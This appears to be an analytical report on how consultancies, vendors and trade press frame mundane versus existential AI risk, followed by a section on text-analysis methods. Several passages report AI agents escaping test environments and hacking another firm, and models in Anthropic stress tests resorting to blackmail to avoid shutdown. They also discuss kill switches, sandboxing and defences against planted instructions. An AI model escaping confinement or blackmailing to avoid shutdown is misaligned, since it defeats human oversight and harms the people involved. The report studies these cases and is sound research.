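# How writing for business frames AI risk: everyday harms and existential danger

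## Two kinds of AI risk and the people who write about them for business

Companies can turn to many articles, reports, courses and blogs about which dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) deserve their attention. Consultancies, software vendors, analyst firms, trade magazines and trainers write most of this business-facing commentary, usually while selling something to the companies they advise. A recurring question is what managers should do about the possibility that AI could end human civilisation when they already have data leaks, biased software and lawsuits to deal with.

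Two articles for executives in charge of their companies' technology give opposite advice about existential risk. In TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, the journalist George Lawton reports the view of the AI ethicist Abhishek Gupta and others that people who manage AI risk should learn about the "actual risks" and leave "muddled musings about existential threats" alone. Lawton's list of likelier dangers includes bias, hallucinations (false output that a model presents as fact), privacy risks and security breaches. In SiliconANGLE's *AI's existential risks* (2025), Adriano Koshiyama urges chief information officers (CIOs) to understand existential risk and act now. A customer had asked Koshiyama for a presentation on the subject. Koshiyama co-founded Holistic AI, which sells a platform for governing companies' AI systems.

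Koshiyama and Lawton give nearly the same practical advice. Koshiyama recommends AI governance, transparent models, support for sensible regulation and a "kill switch" for halting AI before it escapes human control. Lawton recommends ranking risks by probability and severity, monitoring systems continuously and keeping a procedure for overriding automated decisions. A manager could follow both lists without deciding whether extinction is a serious possibility.

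### Where everyday risk ends

Everyday (or mundane) AI risk is harm from AI that is already happening or is an ordinary business hazard, such as errors, bias, data leaks, fraud, lawsuits and job losses. Existential AI risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. It can be either kind of risk, because it may be a small incident or a catastrophe.

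Business writers use the word "existential" more loosely than this. Koshiyama applies it to anything that threatens human survival "or drastically alters civilization", which would include the steam engine. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University whom Lawton interviewed, counts marketing software that lures people into harmful purchases as a realistic existential risk that is already here. *The Dual Edge of AI*, published by the vendor Workalizer, uses the word for threats to a company's "data integrity, reputation, and operational stability".

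Fixed definitions do not settle every case either, as cyberattacks show. Lawton counts security breaches among the dangers that talk of doom distracts from, while Koshiyama puts cascading failures of AI in cybersecurity, finance and the military at the near end of a spectrum of existential risk. An intruder who uses AI to break into one retailer has committed an ordinary crime. The same technique used against power grids and hospitals in many countries at once would be a different kind of risk, but nobody can say exactly how many victims it takes to move from one category to the other.

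The problem also arises when an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, exceeds its permissions. The business press calls such a program a rogue agent. According to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents left a test environment and hacked into another AI firm, Hugging Face, while trying to complete the test. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Measured by its results, the episode was an everyday security incident. But Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that more capable agents with the same disposition could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of them might take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

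That argument depends on a forecast that capability will grow quickly while the agents' behaviour fails to improve. The incident is evidence about the behaviour but provides little evidence about the forecast. It is also imperfect evidence about agents in ordinary commercial use, since the companies involved in this and similar episodes had removed safeguards to test the limits of their models. The damage Amodei describes, potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, is much too large to count as an everyday harm, but civilisation could recover from it, so it would not be existential unless it grew further.

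### Who writes, and what they sell

Consultancies sell advisory projects to executives and boards. KPMG's *Voice of the CIO* (2025) describes AI as moving from hype to "pragmatic implementation", which consultants help clients with. Industry analysts sell research subscriptions, advice and conference places, mostly to the people who choose a company's technology. Gartner's *5 Insights CIOs Shouldn’t Ignore* also promotes the firm's conferences and client services. Forrester (2026), a smaller competitor, reported contract value of $281.9 million for the third quarter, 3.5% less than a year earlier.

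Analysts can sell caution as well as enthusiasm. In *Predictions 2026*, Forrester expected companies to put off a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027 and advised them to invest in AI governance and staff training. In November 2026, Gartner's analysts were telling CIOs to apply the brakes, as Martins (2026) reported in *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI to balance value*. They argued that careless use of AI does the most to slow its momentum, so their advice was meant to keep adoption going.

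Software vendors sell products to the companies whose risks they describe, and their employees are also quoted as experts in other people's articles. Lawton quotes staff from the technology companies SAS, Abbyy and Inrupt. Inrupt's Davi Ottenheimer advises buyers to ask any vendor that talks about safety where it enforces its controls. The question is a good one, but it also suits Inrupt, which sells secure data-sharing software. Trainers sell courses to personnel departments and individual employees. A vendor educator is a company or trainer that publishes explanatory material about AI and also sells AI products, courses or services. Such material can start by separating the two kinds of risk. The full title of Best Practice AI's *What are the most significant near-term AI risks for businesses* goes on to distinguish those risks from "longer-term existential concerns".

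Trade publications give away many of their articles and sell advertising to technology companies that want to reach their readers. Some also give vendors space, as SiliconANGLE did with Koshiyama. General business magazines also earn money from subscriptions and events. Business schools sell degrees and executive education to managers and their employers, and some of their public advice appears alongside what they sell. For example, Darden School of Business' *AI Disruption and How Leaders Can Manage the Challenge in 2026* (2026) appeared on the school's executive education pages. Schools also work directly with companies. AI at Wharton's *The Next Phase of Digital Transformation* presents both a report co-written with a partner at GBK Collective and a project with the company Informatica.

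AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell companies access to their models. Several of the most prominent extinction warnings also come from these laboratories, and the combination invites suspicion. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that such a warning can advertise the technology's extraordinary power.

None of this makes the advice wrong, and people with a commercial interest in AI do not all frame its risks the same way. Koshiyama sells AI governance and wants executives to think about extinction. Shibani Ahuja, data and AI strategist at Salesforce, which sells AI software, plays down the alarm in *Let AI go 'a little bit rogue,' says SharkNinja CIO* (Gerut, 2026). She argues that laboratories deliberately provoke models into misbehaving during tests, and that coverage neglects the controls businesses build around the models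 they use.

### A company's risk and society's risk

Listed companies in the United States must disclose their significant risks to investors. Legally, a fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor's decision. In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude, in light of the company's activity as a whole, so a risk is judged by its significance to the company.

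Everyday risks fit this test well. A leak of customer records costs a retailer fines, legal fees and lost sales, and its accountants can roughly estimate each. Extinction fits badly, even if one accepts a high estimate of its probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). A board that accepted this number would face at least a one-in-ten chance of losing the entire company, a very large risk by any commercial standard.

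Investors and boards would find it hard to use a warning that AI could cause human extinction. A shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares, so the financial loss is the same whether the company collapses through fraud or humanity dies out. The warning also doesn't help anyone choose between two retailers, since extinction would end both. Managers keep a risk register, a ranked list that gives each risk a likelihood, an impact, controls and an owner. A retailer has no control to list for extinction and nobody to put in charge of it, so the risk can be missing from the register even if every director believes in it.

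Some other harms to society benefit the company. An employer that replaces staff with AI saves their wages, while the workers and the public bear much of the cost of unemployment. In *Potential Enterprise Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the lawyer Michael Peregrine (2026) asks boards to consider both their own organisation and society, and treats "rogue" AI and the mass displacement of workers as risks to both.

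Executives sometimes answer a question about society with evidence about their company. At the conference in Gerut's article, Athina Kanioura, PepsiCo's strategy chief, said that AI "won't kill us" and that PepsiCo would be the first to stop using it if she felt otherwise. PepsiCo's experience is good evidence about the tools it uses, but the laboratories' warnings concern more capable systems, which PepsiCo neither builds nor controls. For the laboratories, risks to society and risks to the company are much more closely linked, because their own products would cause the harm. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public.

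### From the 2023 statement to the warnings of September 2026

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. International AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025. *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, welcomed the change, arguing that other harms were more urgent while resources were short and that AI firms were not close to building anything that could threaten humanity. KPMG's remarks about leaving hype behind also date from the summer of 2025.

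The second of Brookings' grounds soon looked outdated. The commentary dismissed the idea that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician. Fourteen months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The argument from scarce resources does not depend on Brookings' forecast, but it is harder to make when the danger no longer looks remote.

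On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after three years of work there and at OpenAI, wrote on the social network X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Forlini counted more than 150 million views within two days. Hubinger answered in public that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. It called for a slower pace of improvement in AI models, though not for a halt, and set out three steps:

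- Outside evaluators get employee-like access to each laboratory. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, quickly agreed that the industry should slow down and acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", according to ABC News. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a skeptic, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. Amodei has since published a second essay, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through its proposed principles for legislation.

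Business writers drew different lessons from that September. Forlini, in *Fortune*, objected that Coxon had given the public and regulators nothing specific to act on. In the same magazine, ten days after Coxon's post, Lichtenberg (2026) argued in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* that the problem was companies adopting AI too slowly. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school, accepted that AI could threaten humanity and warned against leaving prevention to a handful of technology companies in *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* (Walther, 2026). Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with a new book on AI, agreed that people should worry about the apocalypse but said in an interview that the focus on it was "stealing all the attention" (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).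 This is the distraction claim, the idea that attention to existential AI risk comes at the expense of present harms.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Close reading can show how a particular text makes one risk look pressing and another remote. Critical discourse analysis is a form of close reading that focuses on how language assigns authority, responsibility and blame. A handful of articles cannot show what business-facing commentary does in general, so researchers use content analysis to test whether a pattern holds across hundreds of texts. They code a defined body of writing by fixed rules and count the results. Prospectuses and the annual reports that US listed companies submit on Form 10-K record what companies tell investors when they could face legal action for a misleading statement.

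Theories about incentives may explain why a consultant or vendor might prefer to discuss one risk and not the other, but they don't prove that anyone acted on those incentives. Testing whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms requires experiments in which researchers show a text about extinction to randomly chosen participants, then compare their concern for present harms with that of the other participants. Surveys can establish what executives say worries them, though the sponsor may sell the remedy. Learning what companies actually do requires observing their practice, such as the controls they install and the incidents they handle, and even then it is hard to tell whether anything they read made a difference.

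## What consultancy, vendor and trade articles say: a close reading

Business articles that mention both everyday and existential AI risk tend to arrange them in a few ways. The articles below show that these arrangements exist but not how common they are, because the articles were hand-picked, and anyone looking for a particular arrangement, such as a warning that ends in a checklist, will find examples. The selection also favours articles that mention extinction. Many business articles on AI risk may never mention it, so they contain nothing on the subject for a close reading to quote.

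### One IBM page from top to bottom

*What is AI safety?*, one of IBM's free explainers for a business audience, gives each kind of risk its own heading. Amanda McGrath and Alexandra Jonker of IBM wrote it. It is undated, but its newest footnote cites a survey from May 2024.

McGrath and Jonker begin with a broad definition, in which AI safety should benefit humanity and minimise harm, but the first risks they name are narrower: bias, data security and vulnerability to outside threats. To explain why safety matters, they cite a 2023 poll in which 83% of respondents worried that AI might accidentally cause a catastrophe. They call such concerns "not unfounded", citing a survey in which 44% of respondents said their organisations had suffered from AI, for example through inaccuracy or cybersecurity problems. This second survey is evidence of everyday harm and doesn't show whether a catastrophe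 is more or less likely.

McGrath and Jonker state in their own voice that AI systems can amplify society's biases, but they attribute the larger risks to others. They write that "experts also worry" about machines more intelligent than humans, and that unnamed "critics" say such systems would threaten humanity's existence. In the next paragraph they return to business, writing that safe AI builds consumer trust and guards against legal liability.

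Six types of risk follow, in this order:

| Risk | Who or what causes the harm | Closest remedy on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Incomplete or misleading data | Bias detection, more diverse data |
| Privacy | AI systems that access or expose personal data | Encryption and access control |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Human oversight |
| Existential risks | Highly advanced systems "if mismanaged", and an AI race | None of its own |
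| Malicious misuse | "Bad actors" | Security protocols |
| Cybersecurity | Hackers | Security protocols, adversarial testing |

IBM's entry on existential risk is fourth of six and the longest, but it gives no example of the harm. The bias entry describes an AI tool that turns down mortgage applicants from certain backgrounds and prefers a man to a woman for a job. Under existential risk, McGrath and Jonker write that advanced systems "might potentially act in ways that endanger humanity", but they don't explain how, and they cite the 2023 statement on extinction in place of an example. "Might potentially" is the strongest hedge on the page, although they also hedge about privacy and cybersecurity.

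In the six entries, the only people who actively do harm are criminals, while data causes bias and autonomous systems slip out of control by themselves. McGrath and Jonker say humanity is in danger if advanced AI is mismanaged, but not who might mismanage it or who is running the AI race. AI companies appear later, in a section about responsibility, which describes IBM, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic as "at the forefront of AI safety efforts". Elsewhere, in a statement about its safety commitments, IBM (2025) described the causes differently, calling AI a tool that "performs according to how it is developed, trained, tuned, and used". On that description, developers and users would be responsible for much of what goes wrong.

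None of the seven safety measures that McGrath and Jonker list is specific to existential risk. The nearest thing is alignment, which they define as encoding human values and goals into AI models and mention mainly as work for researchers, developers and nonprofits. Their remedy for loss of control is circular. They warn that without human control it might be impossible to stop a misbehaving system, and they recommend maintaining human control. This doesn't address the harder case, in which people believe they control a system until they try to stop it.

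IBM sells several of the remedies. The page ends with links to watsonx.governance, its software for managing and monitoring AI, and to consultants who help companies prepare for the European Union's AI Act. Beside another link, IBM promises that governance will help "accelerate adoption and innovation". An IBM article that PublicNow (2024) redistributed describes the same software as a way to monitor accuracy, fairness and bias. A reader worried about bias can therefore go straight from the explanation to a product demonstration, while for extinction the page lists some nonprofits.

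### One entry in a long list

Thomas, in *18 Risks and Dangers of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, opens with the threat of an AI takeover but then gives it little prominence. The technology site Built In published the list and updated it in January 2026. The article begins with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, warning that machines "could decide to take over". A box near the top names nine dangers, from job losses to psychological harm, but leaves out a takeover, which is number 15 of the 18 in the full list, between mental deterioration and copyright infringement. The section on remedies starts with Hinton insisting that the problem isn't just science fiction. The first remedies after that are for companies to monitor their algorithms, compile good data and explain what their algorithms find.

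Under number 15, "Uncontrollable Self-Aware AI", Thomas describes AI that becomes conscious and then acts beyond human control, and mentions a former Google engineer who believed that a chatbot was sentient. The same entry cites much better evidence from a stress test by Anthropic, in which some leading models resorted to blackmail and leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. A model doesn't need to be conscious to do that, and putting both cases under this heading makes an observed behaviour look as speculative as the sentient chatbot.

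Bernard Marr, who advises companies and writes business books, puts existential risk last in *The 15 Biggest Risks Of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He published the list within weeks of the 2023 statement on extinction. He leaves the remedy to "the AI research community", which gives managers nothing to do about this risk. Its position need not mean it is the least important, since neither Marr nor Thomas claims to rank the dangers, and Marr calls it "paramount" that advanced AI should not threaten human existence.

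The IBM article, as republished by PublicNow, lists existential dangers fifth of ten, after the environment and before copyright. It gives every danger the same prompt, "Take action", whatever its size. On existential dangers, IBM's writers concede that superintelligent AI may sound like science fiction but add that "organizations can get ready for these technologies". That sentence presents superintelligent AI as a technology to prepare for and doesn't mention the danger.

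A list at least brings extinction to the attention of managers who might not have looked for it. But it doesn't help them compare a remote danger to everyone with a likely lawsuit against their own company, because both get the same size heading and a paragraph or two.

### "The real risk" is something nearer

Some writers dismiss the larger danger before they name a smaller one. *What Are The Real Risks Of AI?*, an undated post from Marketing AI Institute, a company that trains marketers, calls existential fears "overblown" and the actual risks "more mundane than sci-fi horror stories". Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner that ran over an elderly dog's mess on the living-room floor and spread it through the whole house. The machine could not handle a situation outside its training, and the post asks what would happen if a similar system were trading in financial markets or controlling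 weapons.

That's a memorable lesson about simple machines in unfamiliar situations, but it has no bearing on whether much more capable machines could be dangerous, which is the fear the writer set out to counter. The company advertises its introductory AI course above the text.

*Is AI Dangerous?*, an article from March 2024 by the course provider Coursera, relies on a similar argument. The current version, which cites job statistics retrieved on 29 September 2026, says AI "will probably not conquer civilization in the near future" because most of the systems people encounter are "narrow AI", built for a single job such as recommending a film or finding a route through traffic. But a claim about most systems can't settle whether the most capable ones are dangerous. By September 2026, several laboratories had disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments. The article also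 gives the median salary of a data scientist twice and recommends a Google course that teaches AI skills in as little as four hours.

Tableau's *What are the risks of artificial intelligence (AI)?* divides the dangers into "real-life" and "hypothetical" ones, so readers know which to take seriously before reading about any of them. The real-life risks are privacy, bias, physical safety and legal responsibility. The hypothetical ones are AI programmed for harm and AI that pursues a good goal destructively. Tableau sells data visualisation software, and an offer of a free trial interrupts the real-life section. The division has aged badly. The article, written before the EU passed its AI Act, lists autonomous weapons as a hypothetical risk, whereas Thomas writes that an old prediction about such weapons "has come to fruition". Tableau doesn't dismiss the hypothetical risks, though, and argues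 that work on safety now could prevent much worse outcomes later.

Lawton's choice of nouns in TechTarget has a similar effect. People who fear superhuman AI are "doomsayers", and Sam Altman and Elon Musk are "staunch American AI doomerists", while "AI experts and ethicists" provide the practical advice. Yet Lawton also quotes a warning from Hinton, and few people in the field are more expert. The ethicist Brian Green redefines existential risk to include a nearer danger, manipulative marketing. Because such marketing is already happening, Green argues, the existential risk is "100% real". This argument works only if manipulative marketing threatens humanity's survival. Green comes closest to explaining how it could by suggesting that attention-grabbing content blinds people to important issues.

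Writers can also use the word "immediate" to sort risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, applies a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meant for policymakers, to "business crime risk". It says that for companies "the immediate issue is misuse", and its examples are fraud, impersonation and computer break-ins. That is a reasonable thing for lawyers to tell a client who worries about fraud. Putting urgent harms first doesn't prove a sales motive, since the think tank Brookings did the same and had no governance software to promote.

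### From the danger to a checklist

Other writers take the danger seriously but recommend a response that doesn't match it. Koshiyama's article for SiliconANGLE starts with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that puts its own survival ahead of the crew's safety. Koshiyama's spectrum of existential risk runs from near-term breakdowns in critical systems, through AI that can challenge human governance, to a superintelligence that might make "irreversible decisions for civilization". Koshiyama's strongest warning is that once AI can improve itself exponentially, "traditional oversight mechanisms may become obsolete".

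The four steps that Koshiyama later gives CIOs, from governance to the kill switch, are all traditional oversight mechanisms. If the warning is right, they could fail when they are most needed. They would still help with the near-term breakdowns, and perhaps Koshiyama means them for those, but the article never makes that distinction. Koshiyama also writes that governance can help companies "speed AI deployments", which is an odd goal if the technology might escape human control.

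Lawton follows the argument about doomsayers with practical advice, including seven questions from Kimberly Nevala, an adviser at the software company SAS. Nevala first asks how a system could go astray or make errors, which a company could immediately ask about its customer service chatbot. But Nevala also asks what the system might influence beyond the company's control and what second- and third-order effects could follow, and those questions go well beyond everyday risk. Nevala also argues that tackling existential risks will require dealing with the dangers of the AI that companies use today. If that is true, the choice between the two kinds of risk matters less than Lawton implies in most of the article.

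### Permissions, logs and off switches

Consultants' advice about AI agents turns loss of control into a set of engineering tasks. In *Trust in the age of agents*, a McKinsey podcast episode from March 2026, the host, Lucia Rahilly, asks what happens when an agent goes off track. Rich Isenberg, a McKinsey partner, recommends the original *Terminator* film as one possible answer and adds, "That probably sums it up." Within a few sentences he is discussing kill switches and the logs that should trigger them automatically, because agents move too fast for manual decisions.

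Earlier in the conversation, Isenberg describes an Anthropic simulation in which an agent with access to company emails learned that an executive who was discussing its shutdown was also having an affair, and attempted blackmail. Isenberg's lesson for executives is that "the scariest failures are the ones you can't reconstruct", because nobody logged the workflow. A log would help an investigator afterwards, but it wouldn't by itself have stopped the agent, and an agent that resists shutdown is a more serious problem than a gap in the records.

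Rahilly later brings up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking, and asks what new categories of risk boards should expect. Isenberg replies with five questions for boards to ask:

- Do we have a complete inventory of agents and their owners?
- How do we match each agent's autonomy to the risk?
- Do our agents have verified identities and the minimum access they need?
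- Can we reconstruct decisions from end to end?
- Do we have a real plan for undoing the damage?

They are sensible questions about the agents that companies already run. None of them is about AGI.

McKinsey's *AI agents are gaining autonomy. Is governance keeping up?* (2026) builds on Isenberg's description of agency as "a transfer of decision rights". This description makes the company the active party. A company that transfers a right can limit it or take it back, which it can't do after a loss of control. McKinsey published this short note on 22 November 2026, about ten weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. It contains nothing about the slowdown or extinction. It refers leaders to three articles by Isenberg and co-authors, on deploying agents safely, on trust and on the board's role.

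The consultancy Bain makes the strongest case for this approach. Its consultants want the platform that runs the agents to enforce limits in code, because a policy document works only when somebody remembers to check it. Each agent would have its own identity, the minimum permissions for its task and a human accountable for its actions. It would run in a sealed environment with caps on spending and running time and a list of forbidden actions. Before an irreversible step, the agent would state its plan and a human would confirm it. The platform would also keep instructions separate from the documents an agent reads, so that text planted in a supplier's email can't redirect it. The consultants want companies to check the systems an agent has touched rather than trust the agent's own account. They say a company can "at best" hope that an untested off switch will work.

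Controls like these have the advantage of not depending on an agent's good intentions. Bain's consultants acknowledge a weakness. Agents may take thousands of actions a day, too many for any supervisor to check, and an off switch does no good if nobody knows when to use it. The scheme also assumes that an agent can't defeat the platform that confines it, which may be safe to assume of today's invoicing agents but is much less safe for the more capable systems that worry the laboratories' own staff.

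BCS, a professional body that certifies computing specialists, published advice similar to the consultancies'. Its article *Chatbot-only governance is over*, by Victoria Holt, recommends identity controls, human approval, monitoring and rapid shutdown.

The researchers' term "alignment" changes meaning in a similar way. In a press release from the consultancy BCG (2025), its responsible AI lead, Anne Kleppe, warned that agents "can drift from the intended business outcomes" and called for "keeping them aligned to strategy and values". An agent that served a company's strategy at the public's expense would meet the strategy half of that standard.

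### Slow adoption as the greater risk

The *Fortune* article on slow adoption carries Lichtenberg's byline, but its first-person argument is Ryan McManus's. McManus runs a firm that works with boards, chief executives and investors on AI, and is president of the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors. The article opens with news of Coxon's resignation over AI's potential to end humanity and Amodei's call for a slowdown. McManus then introduces "another kind of risk that is not getting discussed", namely that companies will fall behind competitors because they adopt AI too slowly.

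The two positions are compatible in principle. McManus wants companies outside the leading laboratories to speed up, and they could adopt today's models faster while the laboratories built new ones more slowly. But McManus doesn't compare the two risks, or ask whether faster adoption would give the laboratories more money and more reason to hurry.

Ford, the only company whose experience McManus describes in detail, also moved too fast. It installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems disappointed, so Ford rehired veterans to train the systems and mentor younger staff, and later returned to the top of an industry quality ranking. McManus presents this as a caution against haste, which is fair, but it only weakly supports the article's headline.

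BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?*, published in December 2025, is mostly about what can go wrong with AI agents. An agent's picture of the world may become corrupted, or the agent may drift towards the wrong goal, for instance by cutting costs and ignoring safety. It can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it, and several agents can make the same mistake together. BCG recommends classifying these risks, testing agents together in realistic conditions, monitoring them constantly and designing fallbacks from the start. Although it has an interest in selling agents, it also advises companies to ask first whether they need one, since simpler AI can sometimes provide 95% of the benefit.

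BCG's consultants then write that it would be easy to decide that agents aren't worth the risk, but that "this would be a mistake". They point to "good reasons" for the spread of agents, but their evidence is a survey, run partly by BCG, of how many organisations use agents or plan to. This shows that agents are popular, which is weak evidence that they're worth the risk. BCG also argues for governance on the grounds that it helps adoption. It says weak governance may do more harm in the long term than the immediate losses, because companies will lack the confidence to deploy agents at scale.

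In a milder version, safety is a way to go faster. McKinsey's Isenberg tells leaders that the goal "isn't to slow innovation", and Bain's consultants say that governance is "not a brake". Neither leaves much room for the possibility that a company should reject an agent after examining it properly.

### How "rogue" became an ordinary word

In 2023 Marr used "rogue" only for states that might exploit AI. Koshiyama wrote about misalignment in March 2025, and BCG's consultants preferred the term "goal drift" that December. In the earlier articles, loss of control usually appeared near discussion of extinction. On IBM's page its heading came just above the one for existential risk, and Koshiyama treated it as part of the same subject.

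By late summer 2026, after the laboratories' disclosures, rogue agents had become a subject for everyday management advice. In *Govern AI agents before they go rogue*, an opinion piece published by TechRadar on 26 August, Joe Logan observes that few organisations can say exactly how many agents they are running. Kinza Yasar begins TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), published a day later, with models that escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems, but soon explains that an agent needn't be malicious to cause a business problem. Within a few paragraphs, an engineer at a hearing-aid company is describing how an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen it with further actions.

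Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, reports a similar conversion in October. The article ran in CRN, a magazine for firms that sell and run other companies' technology. Alspach concedes that the laboratories' incidents may not apply broadly to ordinary businesses, but Kristin Lowery of the security firm Optiv calls the behaviour "a repeatable risk pattern". Rocky Giglio, who runs Cloud Security Pros, thinks the answer, good security practice, is "almost too simple". His firm sells a service that finds a customer's agents, sets up their identities and collects their logs.

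Even the phrasing has become standard. Fred Rica of BDO tells Alspach that "you can't govern what you can't see", which Alspach calls a truism. Isenberg had already said exactly the same on the McKinsey podcast, and Bain's consultants have their own version.

"Rogue" covers a wide range of behaviour. In *New ethics risks courtesy of AI agents?*, an undated IBM article, Gomstyn and Jonker apply it to chatbots that leaked confidential information, sent offensive messages or gave out a recipe for chlorine gas. A manager who is used to that meaning may well think of an embarrassing chatbot when reading about a "rogue" agent that hacks another company.

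Business writers may have started to take loss of control seriously once it had happened. They may also have made it seem less threatening by treating it as an item in the security budget rather than a question about humanity's future. The articles from 2026 support both readings. The comparison over time is shaky because most of the earlier articles are general introductions, while most of the later ones address people who are already installing agents. Publishers also revise their pages. Lawton conducted interviews for the TechTarget article in 2023, but the current text includes a labour study from 2026 and new state laws that require AI developers to disclose assessments of catastrophic risk. It also contains the language about doomsayers.

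### Articles that break the patterns

Walther's opinion article for Wharton fits none of these patterns. It warns against leaving it to a few technology companies to prevent an apocalypse, whereas on IBM's page such companies lead the safety effort. Walther writes as a humanitarian practitioner who spent more than 20 years at the United Nations.

Some of the dangers in Lawton's article are neither everyday harms nor existential threats. Nell Watson, an AI ethics researcher, fears that AI could automate the methods of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which covertly broke people by gaslighting them, isolating them and damaging their reputations. Watson argues that recommendation systems can already profile a person's vulnerabilities, and that AI agents could exploit those vulnerabilities on a large scale. Such persecution would be far worse than an ordinary business hazard, but humanity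 would survive it. Andrew Pery of the software company Abbyy worries that mass unemployment could push millions of people to the margins of society. Pery dismisses retraining, a favourite corporate remedy, as the "moral placebo" of the AI age.

The most surprising exception is IBM's *What is superalignment?*, which deals directly with AI that is more intelligent than humans and judges current alignment techniques "likely inadequate" for it. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train a second model, which then rewards the first for answers people would prefer. This method relies on human intelligence, so it becomes doubtful once a system can produce work that people cannot judge. The article puts loss of control first among the risks of such systems. Bias, which came first in *What is AI safety?*, is third.

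## Systematic studies of consultancy and AI company texts

Researchers have systematically studied consultancies' reports, big accounting firms' publications and AI laboratories' safety statements. Many of these studies are student theses. The only one that directly compares existential threats with present harms covers a single company, OpenAI.

### How researchers turn texts into evidence

Topic modelling uses a computer to look for themes that nobody has defined beforehand. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), ignores word order and counts only how often each word occurs in each document. It treats a topic as a list of words with probabilities, and a document as a mixture of topics. If a report is 70% about productivity and 30% about security, the chance that any given word in it is "breach" is 0.7 times the word's probability in the productivity topic plus 0.3 times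 its probability in the security topic. The program starts from a guess and adjusts the topics and mixtures until they fit the word counts across the collection. It produces word lists, such as "breach, password, attack", and a person has to decide what each list is about.

A newer approach converts each text into a long series of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A computer then groups similar texts into clusters. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, applied this to short summaries of the speeches. The researchers named the clusters after looking at their distinctive words, their most typical cases and some random ones, and merged those that overlapped. They sensibly kept the clusters out of their statistical tests, since someone else could have chosen a different number of clusters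 or named them differently.

How researchers prepare texts for analysis can matter as much as the model they use. University of Helsinki's *Exploring parliamentary AI debates with computational text analysis* describes how researchers removed common words and parliamentary vocabulary from British debates. They then kept only the sentences that mention AI, because many speakers had used AI as an example in a speech about something else. Applying the same filter to business articles would remove sentences that discuss AI without naming it, such as "It could end civilisation".

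Even after such cleaning, word counts can produce vague topics. *Does Syntax Matter?* (2026) reports that, in tests on political discussions from Reddit, LDA mixed filler words like "just" and "say" into its topics and failed to isolate precise themes. Rare subjects can also be lost. If one article in fifty has a paragraph on extinction, a model with twenty topics will probably group that paragraph under a broader topic, such as regulation.

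Researchers often add sentiment analysis, which uses a dictionary of emotive words or a trained model to score a text as positive or negative. The dictionary method may count "risk", "threat" and "breach" as negative even in an upbeat brochure advertising protection against them.

In coded content analysis, researchers choose the documents, divide them into units such as paragraphs, and write a codebook that defines each category and explains how to handle doubtful cases. Coders then read every unit and assign the codes. Ideally, two people code some of the same material separately to show how much the results depend on the coder. Coders can pick up a single sentence on extinction among thousands, but only if the codebook has a category for it.

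Critical discourse analysis relies on interpretation throughout. In *What is Safety?*, a study of AI companies' documents, De, Lima and Zou (2026) first coded what each text discussed, such as developers' responsibility or measures against harm. They then coded how it discussed these topics, including its metaphors. Finally, they compared the codes across documents and asked what the texts took for granted or left out. In *Catastrophic Yet Beneficial*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics (LSE), Molina Avila (2025) asked how each OpenAI text names people and things, what qualities it gives them, what it argues and from whose perspective, and whether it intensifies or softens its claims.

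An analyst working this way can notice when a sentence about harm doesn't say who caused it, which counting the word "harm" would not reveal. Omissions are harder to judge because every text leaves out most of what it could mention. The analyst needs a reason to expect the missing item, and that reason tends to come from the analyst's own theory. Molina Avila acknowledges that analysts can draw different conclusions from the same material.

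### Opportunity and governance in advisers' texts

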